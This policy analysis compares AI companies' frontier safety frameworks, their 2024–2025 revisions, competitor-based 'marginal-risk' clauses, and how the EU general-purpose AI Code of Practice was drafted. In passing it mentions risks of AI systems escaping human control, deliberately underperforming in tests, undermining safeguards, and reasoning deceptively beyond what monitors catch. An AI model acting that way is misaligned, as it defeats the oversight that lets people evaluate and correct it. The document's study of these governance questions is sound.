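The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted in favour of such clauses that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if several companies judge themselves by each other's behaviour, one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to lower its own.

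### How SaferAI scored the commitments

METR recorded whether an element was present, and Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had committed to. They started from a model of good risk management by Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. In that model, a company works through the following steps:

1. It identifies the risks, including ones nobody has listed before, and works out how each could lead to harm.
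2. It decides how much harm it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity.
3. It turns that limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the safeguards must reach a certain level of strength.
4. It specifies the safeguards in advance, tests them, and keeps testing after release.
5. If the safeguards fall short, it pauses development or deployment until they are good enough.

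The company also needs people with clear responsibility for these decisions and others who can challenge them independently.

Stelling and colleagues turned this model into 65 criteria and scored all twelve frameworks on each one. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the practice, 50% that it addresses the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that its commitment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

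One criterion is whether a company describes the maximum risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

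The table sets the results beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating | Treating risks | Governance | METR's elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9 |
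| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 4 |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | |
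| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | |

Microsoft has all nine elements and scores 18%, so a framework can contain every expected heading and still commit the company to little.

In the last row, an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on every criterion scores 54%, three times the median. The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses a lower figure, 28%, for analysing and evaluating risks. But 28% is OpenAI's score in that area and doesn't include other companies' higher scores on some criteria, so 54% looks like the right total.

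The gap between the median and this best possible score is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Companies can borrow board committees, risk officers and auditors from older industries, and some already have, so most of the others could probably do much better without new science. In analysing and evaluating risks, even the imaginary company scores only 39%, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet.

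Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have found good practices that the leaders could copy, but it is also easy to promise strict measures for a dangerous model if you are unlikely to build one soon. The 54% figure therefore doesn't prove what one company can actually do.

The low absolute scores need even more caution, because the benchmark describes what mature, high-risk industries developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary to be safe. Comparisons between companies are more informative, though a difference of a point or two means little because the scoring involves judgement. The researchers reviewed each other's scores and published their reasons and quotations for all 780, so readers can see which scores they disagree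 with.

There is also a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. G42 earned some of its marks for specific promises, such as annual external audits, but its rank deserves more scrutiny than the others.

The larger limitation is that the study measures documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on the model and its test results), despite having committed to share evaluation results. A framework can also score well even if its thresholds are too high, because the scores reward having a process more than having a good one. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the study. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, while METR's *Published company policies* lists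 five later versions, up to 3.4.

### Where the promises are weakest

No company states how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI comes close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability. Two companies could therefore both promise to keep the risk of a catastrophe "acceptable" while one tolerated a thousand times more risk than the other. The lack of a probability threshold was also the main gap in the Seoul wording on intolerable risk.

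Most capability thresholds are vague too. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, often because they use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is more precise. A model reaches it by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Outsiders could still disagree about whether a model had reached this threshold, but they would know what it requires.

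The matching standards for safeguards are even vaguer. None of the twelve sets a measurable one, such as a promise that attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help will succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a standard, a company that finds a dangerous capability can release the model as soon as its own managers are satisfied with the protections.

Stelling and colleagues looked separately at whether companies promise to put development on hold when safeguards fall short. The best score was only 50%, which four companies shared:

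- Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models, but was less definite about withdrawing a model already in use.
- OpenAI promised to halt development at its "critical" thresholds, but did not address withdrawal.
- Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

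Ratings of the same company can differ greatly with the method, as they do for xAI. METR does not credit xAI with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues give it the joint highest mark for its policy on holding back unsafe systems. Both can be right, because xAI describes an emergency shutdown without committing to one. Stelling and colleagues give the other eight companies 25% or less, including Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft, which all have halting conditions by METR's count. Almost every company wrote itself a weaker rule than the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy such a model "at all".

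Protections against theft and misuse are more developed than protections against loss of control. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses, which earned it 74% for protecting its models. xAI and Naver scored 0% on the same measure. For loss of control, the median score was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That may be an honest account of an unsolved problem, but it doesn't explain what they would do if a model reached the threshold before the research succeeded.

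The companies also do little to look for dangers they have not already thought of. Nine score zero on processes for identifying unknown risks, and the others score 10% or less. But new models sometimes have unexpected abilities, and a framework that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks would not help a company notice another kind of threat.

It is usually clear who makes the decisions, but they are often the people under the most commercial pressure. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say, and OpenAI's leadership can still act without its Safety Advisory Group. Seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit.

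G42 and Anthropic have gone further. G42 promises annual external audits of whether it follows its framework, and Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year. Anthropic limits those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that staff wrote a required safety report without judging whether its conclusion was right. None of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

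Companies promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part, but a company can name an outside tester and still control what the public learns from the test.

### A second opinion in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reached a similar verdict in July 2026. Its index covers nine companies, which a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded on evidence the institute had collected. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. None of these last four had published a framework.

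The ranking is close to SaferAI's, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's own panel did only the grading. The panel had more freedom than SaferAI, since it could weigh the indicators as it liked and consider factors outside the frameworks. For example, it gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

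Signing the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework did little to raise a company's grade. Zhipu signed and received the same grade as Alibaba, which had not signed, and Mistral signed but did worse than Alibaba.

The panel's criticisms of the published frameworks were also familiar. Reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and objected that OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisers. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind had authority to halt a deployment. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The newer frameworks were fuller than earlier ones, but reviewers found that several leading companies had weakened their pause commitments.

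The index adds some evidence about practice, though most of it comes from the companies. Anthropic reported in the institute's survey that most of the policies and safeguards in its framework were fully in operation, and the index records the same status for Meta. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs, two years after the Seoul pledge. The institute could not verify official reports, so it had to assume they were truthful.

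## Framework revisions before the EU code

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all rewrote their safety frameworks between the Seoul summit and the publication of the EU code in July 2025. The Seoul commitments allowed this if companies announced the changes and gave their reasons. The revised frameworks required more evidence before a release, but they dropped many fixed numbers and gave the companies more freedom to respond to competitors.

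Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic made two smaller amendments in March and May 2025, the second in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025.

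### Risks covered

OpenAI narrowed its list the most and now tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

- Persuasion left the framework altogether. OpenAI argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm, and it relies instead on usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported concern that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, but a definition based on deaths and economic damage was always going to exclude harm to elections.
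- Nuclear and radiological threats became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold that blocks a release. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that a builder would also need fissile material.
- OpenAI split autonomy in two. Self-improvement is still tracked, but long-range autonomy and self-replication are research categories, because OpenAI considers its understanding of them immature. It added research on models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards.

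Anthropic also narrowed its triggers for stronger safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, any capability that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse required them. Version 2.0 has thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a list for further investigation, explaining that the right threshold was unclear and that defenders might benefit from the same capabilities. It made self-replication a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first specified did not justify ASL-3 safeguards.

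Google DeepMind's revised framework covered more risks overall. The company extended the biological category to all CBRN threats and added "deceptive alignment", its term for an AI system deliberately undermining human control. It removed the separate autonomy category, saying that the new section covered most of the serious risk.

### Thresholds and testing

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model as dangerous if it passed at least half of a set of autonomy tasks. Under version 2.0, Anthropic must instead make the case that a model is far enough below each threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model has crossed it. This is stricter when the evidence is unclear, but harder for outsiders to check, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough.

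One of the new thresholds for AI research includes numbers. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Together, these increased effective compute about 35-fold a year. A model crosses the threshold if it helps to compress two years of such progress into one, which means growth of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in a year. In version 2.1 Anthropic separated this from the lesser ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It also made the policy stricter by adding a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes.

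All three companies loosened their testing schedules. Anthropic kept its fourfold interval in effective compute but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science could not support such a precise figure. Anthropic had failed to keep both of the rules it relaxed. To its credit, it disclosed on its update page that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

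Google DeepMind had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning, but now intends to test them "regularly". OpenAI dropped its promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now tests the frontier models it plans to release and AI agents that substantially extend what such systems can do, even if only its own staff use them. It tests earlier in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A dangerous model that OpenAI has not yet decided to release could therefore go longer without a test, especially if the forecasts are wrong.

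### Required safeguards

Google DeepMind strengthened this part of its framework the most, having left it largely blank in 2024. It now recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It recommends level 2 for models that cross the CBRN or cyber thresholds, level 3 for those that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that can fully automate it. However, these are recommendations to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind adopts RAND's principles but not its specific measures.

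For public releases, Google DeepMind now requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced severe risks to an appropriate level. A corporate body must approve the safety case before general release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies the change by arguing that every critical capability deserves this scrutiny.

Anthropic's framework changed from prescribing steps to requiring results. The 2023 version required experts to spend many dozens of hours attacking the model on each topic, and required records to be stored for 30 days. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get help from the model in causing a catastrophe. The new standard addresses safety more directly, because a company can complete the required hours without making its model safe, but an outsider could have checked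 the old standard more easily.

Version 2.2 weakened Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard by no longer requiring it to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a method of bypassing its safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft by a few employees. A bypass may be more likely, but a single thief could also give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

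OpenAI no longer scores models again after adding safeguards, an approach it now called "flawed". Instead, staff must identify the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and report how well those safeguards work. The old rule allowed release only if a model scored medium or lower, while the new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final judgement.

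### Conditions for stopping

If Anthropic cannot put ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, version 2.0 sets out three responses:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If interim measures are not enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights.
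3. It will pause the training of any model that is at least as capable until ASL-3 security is ready.

The second response is stricter than the 2023 policy, under which leaders would only consider deleting weights and expected to withdraw models only rarely. The interim measures loosen the policy by letting Anthropic avoid a halt if two of its executives consider them an equivalent substitute. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

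Anthropic also removed two promises that made a pause more credible. It no longer commits to managing its finances so that it can afford one, only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". In 2023 it had also promised to define ASL-4, the next level of danger, before training any model beyond the ASL-3 warning signs. Version 2.0 requires that definition only before deployment. Version 2.1 replaced the practice of defining each level in advance, which Anthropic said added needless complexity, with a review of all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

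OpenAI clarified its rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches a "critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Under the old rule, it could continue if safeguards brought the score down to "high". How strict the new rule is depends on future standards that OpenAI will write itself, and it expects to update the framework before any model reaches that threshold.

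Google DeepMind still makes no firm promise to stop development. It says only that its response "may involve" a hold when existing safeguards may be insufficient. It requires a safety case for general release, but not for training or restricted releases. The company lists future research as its only measure for models whose deceptive reasoning its monitors could no longer catch.

### The marginal-risk clause

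In 2023 Anthropic refused to count rivals' language models when measuring the danger of its own. Thirteen months later it added a marginal-risk clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor is careless, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

OpenAI added a clause to its framework in April 2025, reasoning that a competitor's unsafe model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Two passages in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework have a similar effect.

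| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | A competitor develops or releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols, or similar models are already widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
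| Permitted change | Lower the required safeguards | Adjust the safeguards for that type of risk | Not adopt some protocols, or adjust recommended security levels |
| Conditions | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, tell the public, and stay more protective than the competitor | None stated |

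OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the event has happened, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast about a rival. But OpenAI would need few safeguards to stay "more protective" than a company with almost none. OpenAI's public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the trigger more narrowly than the framework does, mentioning only a competitor's release of a high-risk system and not its development. The framework also includes a separate instruction for the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. That instruction has none of the clause's conditions, so competitors could influence a decision even if OpenAI never invoked the clause.

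The case for such clauses rests on a collective-action problem, in which each company bears the burden of its own precautions but the benefit depends on what the others do. Google DeepMind applies this argument to security. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and four of them protect their weights at great expense. A thief will steal from the fifth, so the four have spent that money, and perhaps slowed their research, without making the world much safer.

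Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments has no exception for competition, so it does not allow this reasoning. Suppose a company has set its limit at a 0.1% yearly chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe, and a rival's unprotected model already carries a 5% chance. If the company relaxes its safeguards, its own model's risk rises to 0.5%. A marginal-risk clause might allow this increase because 0.5% is small beside the rival's 5%, but it is five times the company's own limit.

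No company has published a limit of that kind, so a breach would be harder to prove. But Anthropic describes its required safeguards as intended to reduce a model's risk to acceptable levels. If it weakened them for an equally capable model, it would have to explain why the remaining risk was still acceptable. Having the clause does not break the Seoul pledge, but using it probably would, unless the company had already made its threshold depend on competitors' conduct or relied on the preamble's permission to change its approach.

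Defenders of the clauses can reply that a fixed threshold may make the outcome worse. If a cautious company keeps its promise to stop and its rivals continue, customers and researchers may move to the rivals, and the most capable models will then come from the companies with the weakest safeguards.

This is a serious objection to an unconditional pause, but it does not justify every relaxation. A misuse filter delays a company far less than a halt in training, so the company can often keep the filter and stay competitive. The company also has an incentive to judge its rivals careless, since it benefits from that conclusion. Fortune reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of OpenAI's clause.

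METR's original escape clause dealt with this problem better, because a company had to press for regulation before it continued. Anthropic promises to do so only if it lowers its safeguards, and it no longer has to consult governments first, as its 2023 emergency exception required. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered the subject in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

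### Whether the companies explained the changes

All three companies announced their new versions and gave reasons for many of the changes, so they met the Seoul condition in part. OpenAI was the most open about competitors, since it included the marginal-risk clause in both its change log and its announcement. It described the clause as a clarification, although the 2023 release rule that METR quotes contains no such exception. It gave detailed reasons for dropping persuasion and moving nuclear threats, but did not explain why it would no longer test at every doubling of compute. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote why it removed its autonomy category, but did not explain why it dropped its testing intervals.

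Anthropic published the most detailed change logs, so its omissions are more surprising. Its list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 leaves out the marginal-risk clause, the end of the promise to prepare financially for a pause, and the later deadline for defining ASL-4. Anthropic explains the clause in a footnote, but readers would have to compare the two policies to learn that it had reversed its position.

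Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and warned that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell a reasonable adjustment from an unjustified weakening. A marked-up copy of each new version would remove most of the difficulty of finding the changes. Anthropic's update page has one for version 2.2, which changed a footnote, but not for version 2.0, which rewrote the policy.

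## How the EU code was written

The EU wrote its code while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were revising their frameworks. The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting and chose independent experts to lead it. They began in October 2024, produced three drafts and finished in July 2025. This was ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act and about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect.

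### Who took part

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups. The first group wrote rules on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance inside companies, but only for models that carry systemic risk. The nine people who led these three groups are named on the final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments but wanted regulation alongside them, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

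The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and gave them legal advice. Anyone with a stake could comment. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly a thousand stakeholders were due to attend the working group meetings on the first draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024).

Companies also had their own workshops with the chairs. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) counted more than ten and said that all the Western frontier developers took part in the process. National governments took part through the AI Board, where member states advise on the Act, and the chairs met representatives of the European Parliament. Civil society groups contributed through the working groups, the surveys and some workshops.

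| Text | Published | Survey responses | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mid-November 2024 | 354 | Broad measures and many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336 | Detailed measures, many with numerical indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Due by 30 March | 16 safety commitments, no indicators |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | A separate safety and security chapter |

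The drafting began to fall behind schedule early in 2025. The European Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out three weeks later (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

The indicators in the second draft would have made the code much easier to check. One set a target of publishing each new version of a framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, dropped all of them and told readers not to expect any in the final text. By its own account, the draft sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The AI Office would therefore have more to read but fewer fixed targets to measure a company against.

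### The list of risks

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, listed six systemic risks that every signatory would have to address: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), also by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". It limited manipulation to large-scale campaigns that depend on a model's most advanced capabilities. It also added a second list of risks that companies only had to consider, including privacy violations, major accidents and sexual abuse imagery. Discrimination was later removed from the mandatory list too. Four risks remained in the final text, and Campos lists them as CBRN weapons, loss of control,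 cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The second draft's criteria for selecting risks were that major international reports recognised them, that a model's provider could assess them, and that there was "established practice" for them, including existing work by companies. The last criterion favours risks that companies already study. A company that had never measured how its model affects hiring or lending across Europe would weaken the case for making discrimination a mandatory risk.

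But the drafters did more than copy the companies' lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, a month after the third draft, but the code kept manipulation. Campos thought that no company except perhaps Google DeepMind covered all the usual risks at the time. The final list was therefore longer than most signatories' own lists, though shorter than the drafters' original one.

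### Outside evaluation

Testing by independent evaluators was the most disputed part of the safety drafts. The first draft committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office or a third party. It left open when such testing would be appropriate and who would qualify to do it.

The drafters' notes to the second draft describe the reaction. Companies said that there were too few competent evaluators, that outside tests could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the rule might turn into a system of government approval before release. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing. The drafters' compromise required outside assessment of a risk in only two cases:

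- The company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- The company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

Even then, a company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff. Companies could still reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement.

The first of these conditions resembles a marginal-risk clause. A company could have avoided outside testing of its model if a rival had already put an equally dangerous one on the market.

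The rule then became stricter again. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final version requires independent evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the code, or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. This closes most of the earlier gap, because matching a rival's model is no longer enough if that model has not met the code's requirements, though companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator are still exempt.

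The fear of pre-approval also changed when companies had to report. Under the first draft, a company would have sent the AI Office its risk report before making the decision the report covered. The second draft moved the deadline to release and only encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. It also dropped a rule that the AI Office must receive the same report the company used internally. Some respondents had argued that the rule would harm internal decision-making, and the drafters gave the example of legal departments requiring strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. That concern is plausible, but without the rule a company can send the regulator a more flattering report than the one its managers use.

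### Security against theft

The security requirements, by contrast, became more specific. The first draft called for protection in proportion to the risk, and the drafters asked readers what standard should apply. The second draft set the standard at level 3 on the RAND scale, which Google DeepMind also uses. Companies would have to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced criminals and other non-state attackers, including insiders. The drafters also added specific measures, such as encrypting stored weights, limiting who could access them directly, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. They said that respondents had asked for something more concrete and that they expected feedback on the chosen level.

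The final text does not name level 3, but Campos reads it as requiring essentially the same protection, including against insiders. That would make it stricter than the rules of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two companies with the most developed security rules. Google DeepMind recommended only level 2 for models that cross its CBRN or cyber thresholds. Anthropic had narrowed its standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Campos suspected that Anthropic did so partly because it was not ready to meet the older standard before releasing its next model, and doubted that companies would meet the code's standard by mid-2026.

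The drafters kept a demand that leading companies found difficult. Article 55 probably helped, because it expressly requires adequate cybersecurity, so companies could object to the level of protection but not to the code covering cybersecurity at all.

### Public disclosure

Companies won their largest concessions on disclosure. The first draft committed them to publishing their frameworks and their risk reports on individual models, with some redactions allowed. They replied that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft therefore let them publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards that many already release.

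Under the final text, the public gets only summaries. The code requires companies to estimate how likely their models are to cause serious harm. In Campos's example, a company might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people. The AI Office will see such figures, but Campos did not expect the public summaries to include them, at least at first, because companies worry about how the figures would look.

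The companies had a reasonable legal argument. The Act requires them to inform the AI Office, not to publish a framework, and a code that explains how to comply with a law is a weak basis for adding a new duty to it. But the signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish their frameworks, and twelve had done so by March 2025, so the drafters settled for less than most of the companies taking part were already doing.

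### Pressure from both sides

By the spring of 2025 the drafters faced pressure both to weaken the text and to strengthen it. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that, after the third draft, technology industry bodies said "serious issues remain" and complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments. The European think tank interface described mounting industry opposition to mandatory outside testing and defended such testing as essential to protecting the public.

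In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code as drafted. In June Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act itself. On 3 July the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the Act. The Commission refused and published the code a week later.

Other critics complained that the Commission had already conceded too much. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code would make it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft" and that whistleblower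 protections also seemed weaker. In comments titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing models, praised much of the work on systemic risk but criticised the loss of transparency, which it expected to hurt smaller organisations.

Marcus also answered the complaint about burdens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the systemic-risk rules would cover only about 25 existing models, and the drafters expected them to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time. Testing and reporting would cost a small fraction of what those companies spend on computing power to train a model. This is persuasive about money, but it does not address the companies' other worry, that a regulator's right to see results before a release could gradually become a right to forbid it.

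It is hard to say how much each group achieved. The second draft offers the best evidence, because its authors attached a note to each set of changes explaining whose feedback they had followed. Those notes link the retreats on publication and report timing directly to feedback from companies. For the final round, the chairs' statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* mentions only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The American letter arrived after the third draft, but the final code still included outside evaluation and all four mandatory risks, so the letter did not remove the provisions that companies disliked most. It may have softened some details, in changes that nobody has explained.

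### Traces of Seoul in the drafts

The first draft of the EU code lists the Seoul commitments among the international approaches it draws on, along with a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. It names the AI Act as the most important source.

The wording is stronger evidence than the list. The first draft let companies withhold information that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The same phrase appears in paragraph VII of the Seoul text, and two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have written it independently. The draft also required at least one level at which a risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which closely follows paragraph II. Like paragraph IV, it called for conditions under which a company would not go ahead with a model.

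The second draft cites paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments in a measure on whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in a company's decision to develop or release a model. The first draft had required companies to state when such decisions would need outside input or authorisation, and some readers apparently took this to mean that companies had to involve outsiders. The drafters clarified that a company only had to disclose whether it did so, "in alignment with" the Seoul paragraph. The final chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, keeps this duty to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence a decision.

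So the drafters' clearest citation of Seoul supports one of the weaker duties in the code. Under paragraph VIII, companies were to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, and the drafters cited it to reassure companies that they could still answer that no outsiders do. A voluntary text can also influence a law by giving companies a precedent for how little they need to do.

Company frameworks also influenced the drafts. The first draft gives every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's interval, as an example of when to test a model during training. The second draft changes this to "every two- to four-fold increase", which runs from OpenAI's original interval to Anthropic's. Both intervals date from 2023, so the drafters could have found them without the Seoul commitments. The final text leaves companies to choose and justify their own trigger points. By then OpenAI and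 Google DeepMind had dropped their fixed intervals.

According to Campos, one vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded the British government's AI safety institute, and another, Alexander Zacherl, had joined it very early. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the drafters would have known the commitments well, but that alone does not show which ideas they took from them.

The code also draws on much older industries. Campos points out that its main cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks is standard in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. The Seoul commitments contributed some wording and the idea of a threshold for intolerable risk, but the drafters could have found most of the rest elsewhere.

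### Matching the code to company practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, including Campos (2025), is the most systematic comparison of the code with company practice. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure under the third draft's sixteen safety commitments. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

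The study is good evidence against the claim that the code required things no company had tried. It does not show that companies were complying with the draft, which Stelling and colleagues say they did not set out to judge. A passage can be relevant to a measure but commit the company to much less. For example, a company that writes that it "may" consult outside experts has addressed independent evaluation without committing itself to any.

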